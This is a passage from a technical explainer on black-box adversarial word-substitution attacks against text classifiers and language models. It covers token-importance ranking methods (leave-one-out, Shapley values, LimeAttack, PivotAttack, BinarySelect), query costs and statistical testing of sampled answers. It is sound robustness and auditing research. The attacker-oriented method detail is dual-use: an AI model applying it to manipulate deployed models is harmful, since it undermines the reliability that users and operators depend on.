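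Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from short texts. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with ten random seeds each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. The best methods were replacing tokens with mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed positions, though an outside attacker cannot block attention. On film reviews, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing tokens with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did. Averaging over plausible replacements often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

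The differences between methods almost vanished when Hase and colleagues included texts with missing words in the training data, which lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points on average. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar solution, fine-tuning a model on masked text so that masks are familiar to it. But only someone who controls the target model's training can do this. A developer could also make the problem worse. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a model can treat masked inputs differently from ordinary ones, which inflates removal-based scores without changing its predictions on ordinary text.

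On newer models, a test of whether words matter can give the opposite result when the method of removal changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates scoring methods on six language models, warns that results depend on whether the evaluator masks or replaces tokens. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured this dependence on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then checked how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on a textual entailment task, the tokens ranked highest by attention beat the random sets 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. In 18 of the 56 English-language tests with deletion, the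 chosen tokens did worse than random ones. These rankings came from attention and gradients, so the results do not show that leave-one-out picks the wrong words.

Most of these experiments removed a large part of the text, while leave-one-out removes one word. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points on three datasets, compared with 16 to 26 points when about half the tokens were missing. This suggests that unnatural inputs are a smaller problem for leave-one-out, and would help explain why deletion and unknown-word tokens led to such similar success rates in Yoo and colleagues' attacks. However, accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. A placeholder that lowers the score by 0.09 wherever it appears would leave most labels unchanged but could still raise a comma's rank.

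### Removing a word is not replacing it

Even a perfect measure of removal would not tell the attacker what a synonym will do. Let f(x) be the score of the original text, f(gap) the score without the word, and f(new) the score with the replacement. Then

f(x) − f(new) = [f(x) − f(gap)] − [f(new) − f(gap)].

The left side is the substitution effect, the first bracket is the removal effect, and the second bracket is the effect of putting the new word into the gap. In the invented review from the previous section, removing "superb" lowered the score by 0.47. Putting "excellent" in the gap raises it by 0.49, so that substitution does not lower the score. "Terrific" raises it by only 0.05, which leaves a substitution effect of 0.42.

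A good synonym usually supports the same label as the original word, so the second bracket is usually positive. When it is positive, the removal effect is an upper limit on the effect of the substitution. The attacker therefore has reason to start with words that have large removal effects, and to expect little from a word whose removal changes nothing.

The limit doesn't hold if the new word itself pushes the classifier toward another label. In Kim and colleagues' example, "not" had a substitution effect of 0.522 at a position where the padding token had an effect of 0.089. Substituting "not" would be useless in an attack because it also changes the meaning for a human reader. But a synonym that people read as positive may push a classifier toward "negative", and the removal effect doesn't measure this.

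An attacker needs to rank words correctly by their effects but does not need accurate effect sizes. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) call a method order-faithful if it ranks one intervention above another exactly when its true causal effect is larger. They apply the idea to broad concepts, but it also suits words. Ranking words by the effect of removing them would be order-faithful for an attack if a word with a larger removal effect always had a larger effect when replaced with its best substitute. This is not guaranteed, and Ren and colleagues' attack on a convolutional network changed far fewer words once its ranking also counted the effect of the best synonym.

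### When one word hides another

Leave-one-out also fails when two words have the same effect. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the sentence "This movie is excellent and marvelous." Suppose a classifier gives this sentence a 0.95 probability of being positive, which stays at 0.95 if either adjective is deleted and falls to 0.10 if both are.

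| Adjectives present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only "excellent" | 0.95 |
| Only "marvelous" | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Each word has a removal effect of exactly 0, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.85. An attacker who relies on leave-one-out scores would have no reason to choose either word over "movie".

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way of dividing the joint effect between the words. Start with all the words removed and put them back one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in the score when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

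φᵢ = Σ_T [g(T and i) − g(T)] / [n · B(T)].

Here g(T) is the score when only the words in set T are present, and n is the number of words. The sum runs over every set T that excludes word i. B(T) is the number of sets of the same size as T that can be formed from the other n − 1 words.

In the example, the rest of the sentence can stay fixed, so n is 2. Restoring "excellent" first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95, a gain of 0.85. Restoring it second adds 0. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, (0.85 + 0)/2 = 0.425, and "marvelous" has the same value. The two values add up to 0.85, the effect of deleting both words.

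But Shapley values do not show how many words the attacker has to change. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose a model gives the meaning "beginner" a probability of 0.95 if both words are present and 0.10 otherwise. Each word again has a Shapley value of 0.425. But here removing either word lowers the probability by 0.85, so leave-one-out finds both.

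Qin and colleagues measure such combinations directly. For two words A and B, their interaction effect is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither),

where v is the model's score, for which they use log odds. Calculated with probabilities instead, the interaction is −0.85 for "excellent" and "marvelous" and +0.85 for "green" and "hand". The negative sign indicates that the words overlap, and the positive sign that they work only together.

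Calculating every Shapley value or interaction exactly takes 2ⁿ versions of a text with n words, which is more than a million for 20 words. Many of these versions are missing most of their words, so unnatural inputs are a bigger problem than with leave-one-out. The choice of replacement also affects Shapley values. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a function returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs have a Shapley value of 0.25 if the replacement for one depends on the other, but the values are 0.5 and 0 if it doesn't.

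### Evidence of redundancy

Cheng and colleagues looked for this pattern in Kindle book reviews. They estimated the average effect of a positive word on whether a review was positive, and grouped the results by how many more positive words than negative words were in the rest of the text. The effect was 0.547 when the numbers were equal, 0.459 with one extra positive word, 0.289 with two and 0.239 with three. The effect of a negative word also shrank in size, from 0.493 to 0.207, as the rest of the text became more negative.

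These are effects on labels derived from the reviewers' star ratings, not on a model's output. Cheng and colleagues compared similar texts with and without a word, so they had to make assumptions about confounding that an attacker doesn't need. But a word's effect on a classifier's probabilities can shrink in the same way, even if every word contributes independently to the log odds. Suppose the natural log odds of "positive" start at 0 and each positive word adds 2. With one such word, the probability of "positive" is 0.88, and removing the word lowers it by 0.38. With three, the probability is 0.998, and removing one lowers it by 0.016.

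Redundancy causes the same problem outside sentiment classification. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines questions about long documents, where a fact may appear in both a paragraph and a chart. If one copy is masked, the model can still find the other. The paper checks a benchmark whose makers looked for the source of each answer by masking parts of the page, and discarded ambiguous cases. They kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once, but only 37% of those whose answer had a copy elsewhere. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing one changes little because its clone can still do the work.

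Effects also change as the attack proceeds. Once an attacker has removed "excellent", the removal effect of "marvelous" jumps from 0 to 0.85. Feng and colleagues observed similar changes in a real model. As they shortened a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed just one other word. If an attacker ranks the words only once, on the original text, the ranking can therefore be out of date after the first edit.

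Small changes around the text can also change the scores. Qin and colleagues made minor edits to the template of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions between words changed sign or changed substantially in size. An attacker who measures a token's effect in one prompt may therefore learn little about its effect in a nearly identical one.

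### Necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and colleagues propose to replace average effects with two probabilities that Pearl defined. The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and have label y. It is the chance that the label would have been different without the word:

PN = P(Y(0) ≠ y | T = 1, Y = y, X).

The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the word and have label y. It is the chance that adding the word would have changed the label:

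PS = P(Y(1) ≠ y | T = 0, Y = y, X).

T is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, X is the rest of the text, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the labels with and without the word.

A collection of reviews shows only one of the two labels for each text, so Cheng and colleagues have to assume monotonicity, meaning that a given word never pushes some texts toward "positive" and others toward "negative". For a positive word, the probability of necessity then simplifies to

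PN = 1 − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, X) / P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X).

For example, if 90% of comparable texts are positive with the word and 60% without it, PN is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. Cheng and colleagues consider the assumption mild because "excellent" is rarely negative. It is less plausible for "not", which can make a text either more positive or more negative.

An attacker doesn't need this assumption, because the model can label both versions of the same text. A word is necessary for a label if deleting it changes the label, and sufficient if adding it to a text that lacks it produces the label. In the invented examples, "excellent" and "marvelous" are each sufficient but not necessary for the positive label, while "green" and "hand" are each necessary but not sufficient for the meaning "beginner".

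Leave-one-out scoring tests whether a word is necessary, so it misses a word that is sufficient when another word would also suffice. Feng and colleagues' shortened inputs are closer to a test of sufficiency. Given the paragraph about Tesla, the word "did" was enough to produce the answer. But "did" may not be necessary, so replacing it in the full question might not change the answer. To change a label, an attacker has to find a word that is necessary, or a group of words that are necessary together.

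### Effects on the model and causes in the world

A word can affect a model's output without affecting what the model is supposed to predict. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that reads medical records from several hospitals and predicts diagnoses. Some hospitals see a condition more often and format their records differently, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting markers. Deleting a marker may change the predicted diagnosis, which is a causal effect on the classifier, but the marker does not cause the disease.

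Janzing and colleagues explicitly separate the true features of an object from the values entered into the algorithm, and treat only the entered values as causes of the output. They limit their claims to the causality of "this technical input / output system". Calculating the effect doesn't require knowing the causal relations between the real features.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that changing one feature may change another in the real world, and that an explanation can take these indirect effects into account. *Where and How to Attack* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to attacks. A change in a loan applicant's income also changes their debt-to-income ratio, so an adversarial example that alters only one of them describes an applicant who could not exist. The paper's method therefore updates the features that depend on the altered one.

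An attacker can change one word of a review and leave every other word alone, and the model will still process the result. The edited text may be less coherent, but comparing it with the original is still valid.

Cai and colleagues also recommend not changing the causes of the true label, because that would change the correct answer. They look for features that the model uses but that do not determine the label, such as the background of a photograph. For the same reason, the most useful words to an attacker are those that change the model's output but not a person's reading of the text, like the formatting markers in the medical records.

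### Words and concepts

People who study a model often want to know the effect of something broader than a word, such as a topic or a tone. Gat and colleagues estimate concept effects, for example how the ambiance described in a restaurant review affects a classifier's prediction. If the concept T changes from t to t′, its average effect is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(x) | do(T = t)].

This intervention acts on the writing of the review, not on a finished text. The formula compares the reviews people would write if the ambiance were good with those they would write if it were bad. Confounding is a problem again, because restaurants with a pleasant ambiance may also serve better food. Gat and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, to decide what to hold fixed. They then ask a language model to rewrite the review with a different ambiance but the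 same confounding concepts. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the graph and the rewriting, neither of which leave-one-out needs.

Deleting a word does not remove the concept behind it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) note in *CausaLM* that a classifier could probably still identify a politician from the rest of an article if someone deleted the name. The politician's presence may therefore affect the prediction even if the name's removal effect is zero.

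### What "causal" adds to "importance"

"Importance" can refer to a gradient, an attention score or the result of a deletion, so two scores with that name may not be comparable. To call a score a causal effect, a researcher has to specify what changed, what replaced it, in which text, and which output the change affected. Anyone with access to the same model can then check the score by repeating the two queries, one with the original text and one with the changed text.

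A leave-one-out score can be an exact causal effect and still lead the attacker to the wrong word, because it measures the effect of deleting or masking a word, while the finished adversarial example replaces the word. Whether the attack works depends on the effect of that substitution, which the attacker measures only when trying replacements.

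## What if the model returns only a label or a piece of text?

When a model returns only a label, leave-one-out reveals very little. Deleting a word either changes the label or doesn't, so every removal effect is 1 or 0. In the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", an attacker who saw probabilities could rank nearly all the words. With labels alone, the attacker would see "negative" when "superb" was deleted and "positive" for each of the other eight deletions. "But", whose removal lowered the probability by 0.18, would get the same score as "the".

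When the model returns only a label, an attacker who deletes each word in turn will often score every word zero. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *LimeAttack* that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 points. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", either adjective is enough to keep the label, so the attacker would make six queries and every word would score zero.

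### Masking many words at once

LimeAttack masks several words at a time so that the label changes more often. It then uses LIME to work out which words were responsible. LIME explains one prediction of a complicated model by fitting a simpler model to its behavior on similar inputs.

For a text of n words, the attacker creates n variants, masks a random selection of words in each, and asks the model to label them. The simple model is a weighted sum:

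g = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ · zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is in the variant and 0 if the attacker masked it. The attacker chooses the θ values that bring g as close as possible to 1 for variants that kept the original label and to 0 for the others, with a penalty for using many words. The score of word i is θᵢ.

If a coin flip decides whether to mask each word, θᵢ estimates how much more often the label stays the same when word i is present than when it is masked. This is like assigning icons to forum posts by coin flip, except that the attacker randomizes all the words at once.

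Random masking can also find words that leave-one-out misses. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", the label always stays the same when "excellent" is present. When "excellent" is masked, the label stays the same only if "marvelous" is present, which is half the time. "Excellent" and "marvelous" therefore each have a score of 0.5, and "movie" has a score of 0.

An attacker would get these values with unlimited queries, but n variants give only a rough estimate. In a text of 20 words, about 10 of the 20 variants contain a given word. If the label stays the same in three quarters of all variants, a word with no effect will typically score about 0.2 above or below zero by chance. The attacker can probably spot a word with a true score of 0.5, but can't reliably order words with true scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The attacker must also estimate n + 1 values from only n labels, so the result depends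 partly on the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues want variants close to the original text to count for more, so they weight each one by exp(−d²/σ²), where d should be its distance from the original. Their printed formula uses cosine similarity for d, which is largest for the closest variants, so those variants get the least weight. This would hardly matter in practice, because they set σ to 25 and the similarity is at most 1, which puts every weight between 0.998 and 1.

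More complex methods, including one based on Shapley values, did no better with so few queries. Zhu and colleagues also found that LIME had no significant advantage over deletion when the model returned scores, so this advantage is specific to hard labels.

After ranking the words, the attacker tries up to 50 synonyms for each. If a synonym fails to change the label, the attacker can't tell how close it came, and so can't pick the best of the failures. LimeAttack therefore uses a beam search that carries about ten partly altered texts from one word to the next. A third of them are the closest in meaning to the original, a third are the furthest from it, and the rest are chosen at random. On film reviews, this mixture changed BERT's label 39.3% of the time, compared with 35.8% when the search kept only the closest texts and 31.5% when it kept only the furthest.

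The ranking made a larger difference. When Zhu and colleagues chose the words at random instead, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.1% on film reviews and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. These tests allowed up to 1,000 queries.

With 100 queries and at most 10% of the words changed, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of film reviews against BERT. The best of four earlier hard-label attacks reached 27.0%. Zhu and colleagues also tested LimeAttack on 100 reviews, where it succeeded on 61% against GPT-3 and 25% against ChatGPT. Human judges gave the correct label to 76.7% of the altered reviews and 81.2% of the originals, so most of the altered reviews still conveyed their original sentiment.

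### Finding words that hold the label in place

LIME gives each word its own score and adds the scores up, so it can't represent words that matter only in combination. For example, "hard" and "resist" both sound negative, but "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm" is praise. *PivotAttack* reports that LimeAttack ranked "even" and "it" highest in a longer version of this sentence, while the paper's own method picked "hard" and "resist".

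PivotAttack searches for a small group of words, called a pivot set, that keeps the label in place whatever happens to the rest of the text. The attacker leaves the words in a set S alone, masks others at random, and counts how often the label survives. This gives the set's retention precision,

p_S = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where f(x) is the label of the original text and z is a random variant that contains every word in S. The attack looks for the smallest set with a retention precision of at least 0.85.

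The attacker begins by masking random words in five copies of the text. If the label almost never changes, the attacker gives up on that text to save queries. Otherwise, the attacker tests each word as a pivot set of one, keeps the best, and tests every second word alongside it. The search continues adding words this way until a set passes the threshold or 80% of the query budget is used. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest retention precision of any single word but fell short of the threshold, while "great" and "character" together passed it.

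Testing every candidate equally often would waste queries on words that clearly don't matter. PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is a pull. After every query, an algorithm called KL-LUCB updates a confidence interval for each candidate's retention precision. If p is the precision observed in N queries, the interval contains every value q for which

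N · [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] < β.

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, respectively. β sets how conservative the algorithm is. The algorithm uses its next queries on candidates near the cutoff between the leaders and the rest, where more evidence is most likely to change the order.

The algorithm guarantees that the chosen set's retention precision is within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ. But the experiments set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, which guarantees only a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 100 queries, the search is therefore a heuristic, and only the experimental results can show whether it works.

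Changing the pivot words may also fail to change the label, because a pivot set is sufficient for the label but may not be necessary. For example, "excellent" is a pivot set for "This movie is excellent and marvelous", but replacing it alone doesn't change the label. PivotAttack partly addresses this. If changing the pivot words fails and queries remain, it tries the other words in order of their estimated retention precision, which would put "marvelous" next.

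The table shows success rates in percent with 100 queries. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight language models, used here in small versions with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, respectively. "Zero-shot" means the model received instructions but no training on the task.

| Model | Film reviews, PivotAttack | Film reviews, best of seven rivals | Yelp, PivotAttack | Yelp, best of seven rivals |
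|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 50.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 47.5 | 41.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2 | 60.3 | 39.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 44.1 | 43.1 | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 32.1 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

PivotAttack usually leads, but mostly by only one or two points. Part of its lead may come from a looser limit on how many words it can change, which rises when it has queries left. With the limit fixed at 10% of the words, its success rate on the recurrent network fell to 47.2% on film reviews and 14.4% on Yelp, slightly below the best rival on each. Replacing the pivot set with random words lowered the rates to 46.0% and 13.7%, so most of the successful attacks didn't depend on finding the right words first.

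The highest success rate in the paper, 93.5%, comes from attacking zero-shot Qwen2.5 as it sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. The model classified only 23.7% of these questions correctly before any attack, and every competing attack succeeded on more than 82% of them. Its few correct answers may have been close to guesses that almost any edit could change.

The paper calls PivotAttack query-efficient, meaning that it succeeds more often within a fixed number of queries. It reports how many queries were used for only one task, question answering, where the limit was 300. On that task, PivotAttack averaged 165 queries and succeeded 48.3% of the time, while LimeAttack averaged 126 and succeeded 43.2% of the time.

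### Working back from a changed label

Many hard-label attacks first replace words at random until the label changes, then restore the original words or find better replacements for as many as possible without changing the label back. Near the boundary between two labels, changing a single word can change the label, so labels again help show which words matter.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) finds which positions matter by repeatedly swapping a synonym at one of the altered positions and counting how often changes at each position produce a wrong label. A new candidate is more likely to be worth a query if it changes positions with higher counts. On film reviews, 28.8% of the candidates selected for querying changed the label, compared with 21.8% without the counts.

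With only 50 queries, this attack succeeded on 90.7% of film reviews against BERT, while LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% with 100 queries. But this attack changed 14.0% of the words on average, and LimeAttack could change at most 10%. In a test with 100 queries, volunteers gave the correct sentiment for only 70.4% of the altered film reviews, so some of these texts may not be adversarial examples.

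Which approach works better also depends on the budget and the model. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) gave each attack 1,000 queries and let it change at most 10% of the words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 19.0% of Yelp reviews and HQA-Attack, which works back from a changed label, succeeded on 73.9%. Against zero-shot Qwen2.5 on SST-2, LimeAttack did better, with a success rate of 47.2% compared with 18.5% for HQA-Attack. When the same model was fine-tuned, HQA-Attack did better again, with 37.5% compared with 22.9% for LimeAttack.

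Chen and colleagues also found that different attacks succeed on different texts. They ran three attacks in sequence within the same total budget, which raised the success rate on the fine-tuned model to 42.0%, compared with 18.7% for TextHacker, one of the three, on its own. A text that withstands one attack may therefore still contain words that another could exploit.

### Why one changed answer proves nothing

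PivotAttack prompted the language models to answer with a single digit, so it could treat them as classifiers. A chatbot's sampled answers can differ even for the same prompt.

Suppose a model recommends treatment A in 70% of its answers and treatment B in the rest. Two answers to the same prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If an attacker replaces a token and compares one answer from before with one from after, a token with no effect will seem to matter 42% of the time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) warn against this comparison in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, because each answer is only one draw from a distribution and the attacker needs to know whether the distribution changed.

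If the model chooses from a short list, the attacker can repeat both prompts and compare how often each option comes up. For example, when an AI agent selects a tool, the attacker can count how often the selected tool changes. This takes many queries. If an option comes up about 70% of the time under both prompts, 20 answers to each prompt give a standard error of about 14 percentage points for the difference. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 170 answers to each prompt.

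Free text is also difficult because two answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A useful measure has to treat these as nearly identical.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), by the same three researchers, presents a method for single tokens called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. The researchers designed it for auditors who need to know which parts of a prompt a model's answers depend on. An auditor only has to be able to send prompts and read the answers.

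The method replaces each token with its nearest neighbors, the tokens closest to it in meaning. Rauba and colleagues want to imitate a gradient, so they make the smallest change that text allows. In their experiments, GPT-4 supplied synonyms for each word. The method therefore measures the effect of replacing a token rather than removing it.

For each replacement, the auditor collects a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the altered prompt. A sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector, and the auditor compares these vectors in pairs. Pairs of answers to the original prompt form the null distribution, which shows how much answers vary by chance. Pairs with one answer from each prompt form the alternative distribution. If the token has no effect, the two distributions should be similar.

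To turn the comparison into a single number, Rauba and colleagues use the energy distance. For answers y₁, …, yₙ to the original prompt and y′₁, …, y′ₘ to the altered one, it is

E = (2/nm) Σₐ Σ_b d(yₐ, y′_b) − (1/n²) Σₐ Σ_b d(yₐ, y_b) − (1/m²) Σₐ Σ_b d(y′ₐ, y′_b),

where d is the distance between two answers' vectors, here 1 minus their cosine similarity. In words, it is twice the average distance between the two sets, minus the average distance within each set. The main text of the paper writes this formula with similarities in place of distances, which reverses the sign, but the code in its appendix uses distances.

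In the treatment example, suppose the distance between two answers is 0 if they recommend the same treatment and 1 if they don't. The original prompt yields treatment A in 14 of 20 answers, and the altered prompt yields it in 8 of 20. The average distance is 0.54 between the two sets of answers, 0.42 within the first set and 0.48 within the second. The energy distance is 2 × 0.54 − 0.42 − 0.48, or 0.18.

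This number is hard to interpret alone, because chance differences also make it positive. With 20 answers to each prompt, a token with no effect would score about 0.04 on average in this example. The auditor therefore runs a permutation test by pooling all 40 answers, randomly splitting them into two groups of 20, and recalculating the energy distance, many times over. If the token has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt an answer came from, so the original distance should look like a typical shuffled one. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the original.

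The share of answers recommending treatment A fell from 70% (14 of 20) to 40% (8 of 20), but the p-value is about 0.11, so the drop is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Samples of 20 answers are too small to detect even some large effects reliably.

Finally, the method averages the energy distances and p-values over all the replacements for a token and all the places where the word occurs. This may suit an audit, but it can hide the single effective replacement an attacker is looking for. If one of five synonyms has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the average is 0.40, and the word seems to have little effect. The energy distance also doesn't show whether the answers moved toward what the attacker wants.

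With cosine distance, if all the vectors have length 1, the energy distance equals the squared distance between the two sets' average vectors, so a token that makes answers more varied without moving their average would score zero.

### How strong is the evidence for it?

The evidence consists mostly of examples. In a prompt about a software contract, the method highlighted "agreement", "California" and "AI software" and gave low scores to "product" and "governed". Rauba and colleagues consider these results sensible. In a medical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they conclude that the model is stable. That conclusion is too strong, because averaged p-values are rarely small and a high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent.

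Rauba and colleagues also compared how different models ranked the words. The rankings by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14, and the highest correlation between any two of seven models was 0.44. They attribute this to real differences between the models, but sampling noise could also lower the correlations, and they don't report how closely two runs on the same model agree. Cosine and two other distance measures gave similar rankings, which suggests that the choice of measure matters little but doesn't show that the rankings are correct. They also didn't test whether an attacker could use the highlighted words to obtain a chosen answer.

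### Ten thousand answers and five false alarms

For a prompt of 100 tokens, with 5 neighbors for each token and 20 answers to each altered prompt, the method needs 100 × 5 × 20 = 10,000 answers. Another 20 answers to the original prompt can serve as the baseline for every comparison, making 10,020 in total. The published algorithm collects a new baseline for each neighbor, which raises the total to 20,000. Leave-one-out with scores would need 101 queries for the same prompt, and methods such as those in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) are designed to use even fewer.

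Testing so many tokens also produces false positives. At a threshold of 0.05, a token with no effect has about a 5% chance of passing the test. If none of the 100 tokens matters, about five will still pass, and the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4% if the tests are independent. If 10 tokens do matter and all of them pass, four or five of the other 90 will pass too, so almost a third of the tokens that pass will be false positives. An auditor who tests all 500 replacements separately should expect about 25 false positives if none has an effect.

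Averaging the five p-values for each token doesn't solve this properly. If they are independent, the average almost never falls below 0.05 by chance, but the test also misses many real effects. If they share the same baseline answers, an unusual baseline can lower all five together, so averaging gives less protection against false positives.

The standard remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 100 tokens. This requires more shuffles, because a permutation test's p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1) with m shuffles, as *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) points out. With 500 shuffles, the minimum is about 0.002, so no token could pass. The auditor needs at least 1,999 shuffles, which take more computing time but no extra queries, since they reuse the same answers.

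A stricter threshold also requires larger effects or more answers. In the treatment example, with 20 answers to each prompt, the number recommending treatment A would have to drop from 14 to 2 to meet the corrected threshold. The researchers' paper on hypothesis testing discusses how to control errors across many changes to a prompt, but their algorithm for single tokens does not do this.

False positives do less harm to an attacker than to an auditor. An attacker who picks the wrong token wastes some queries and tries the next one. An auditor might report that a model's legal advice depends on the client's name when it doesn't. Either can check the highest-scoring tokens by collecting new answers for those tokens alone. The answers need to be new because the highest of 100 noisy scores is probably high partly by luck.

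## How many queries does the search for influential tokens take?

Leave-one-out uses one query for every word before the attacker has changed anything. For a text of n words, if the attacker then tries T substitutes at each of m positions, the total is about

n + m · T.

The ranking's share of this total depends mainly on T. Suppose an attack on a 200-word review tries substitutes at 15 positions. Ranking the words takes 200 queries, and testing the substitutes takes 750 with T = 50 substitutes per word or 75 with T = 5.

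Real attacks cover a similar range. TextFooler, which tries up to 50 substitutes per word, used 1,134 queries per IMDB review, about a fifth of them for ranking. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews under strict rules that left few substitutes. Successful attacks took an average of 189 queries with deletion ranking and 55 when the gradient supplied the ranking. The success rates were almost equal, so the attacker needed about 130 more queries per review without the gradient.

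A ranking method that uses fewer queries therefore helps most when texts are long and there are few substitutes to try. But if it ranks the wrong words highest, testing extra substitutions can take as many queries as the ranking saved.

### Searching by halves

In Ghosh and Rusert's BinarySelect method, the attacker queries the model with the first half of the text removed, then with only the second half removed. The attacker picks the half whose removal lowers the original label's probability more, splits it in two, and removes each part in turn from the otherwise complete text. The attacker repeats this until one word is left.

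Each split takes two queries, and a text of n words needs about log₂ n splits. The search therefore takes about 2 · log₂ n queries, or roughly 16 for a text of 215 words.

For example, suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.88 probability of being positive. The search might go like this:

| Removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
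| The plot is thin but | 0.97 | −0.09 |
| the acting is superb | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| the acting | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| is superb | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| is | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.41 | 0.47 |

These six queries find the same word that leave-one-out finds with nine.

The attacker stores the scores in a tree, where each segment branches into its two halves. To find a second word, the attacker resumes the search at the unexplored segment whose removal lowered the probability most. In this example, that segment is "the acting", and the attacker needs two more queries to find "acting".

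Ghosh and Rusert tested BinarySelect on 1,000 IMDB reviews with ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT. The search took 17.2 queries on average to find the top word and 57.0 to find the top ten. Leave-one-out took 230.6 in both cases because it has to test every word. On short news items, BinarySelect took 12.5 queries for one word and 35.9 for ten, compared with 39.5 for leave-one-out.

The simpler pseudocode in their appendix would direct the search to the wrong half, because it scores each half by itself instead of scoring the text without that half. Their diagrams show the removal procedure described here.

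### What the halves can hide

In the invented review, the word with the second-largest removal effect is "but", at 0.18. BinarySelect instead chooses "acting", whose effect is only 0.09. "But" is in the same half as "thin", which makes the review less positive, and removing that half raises the probability. When words with opposite effects share a segment, their effects can cancel out, so the search may skip the segment.

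Redundant words cause a different problem. Suppose the model gives "Excellent acting and a marvelous plot" a 0.95 probability of being positive as long as either adjective remains. Removing either half leaves one adjective, so the probability doesn't drop, and the search has no basis for choosing between the halves and may end on "plot". Leave-one-out also fails here because removing any single word leaves at least one adjective.

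BinarySelect does better if both adjectives are in the same half. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing the second half takes out both and lowers the probability sharply. At the next split, removing either part again leaves the probability unchanged, but the search has already reached the half that contains the adjectives.

BinarySelect and leave-one-out often disagree. Leave-one-out's top word was missing from BinarySelect's top ten in 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, and from ten randomly chosen words in 921. On average, leave-one-out's top ten shared 3.7 words with BinarySelect's top ten and 1.7 with the random words. The 1.7 is suspiciously high, because ten random positions in a text of more than 200 words should match fewer than one of the top ten on average. The count may treat repeated words as matches, which would exaggerate the agreement.

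To see how this disagreement affects an attack's success, Ghosh and Rusert combined each method with WordNet synonyms and attacked BERT. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Texts | Limit on changed words | Queries, leave-one-out | Queries, BinarySelect | Success, leave-one-out | Success, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
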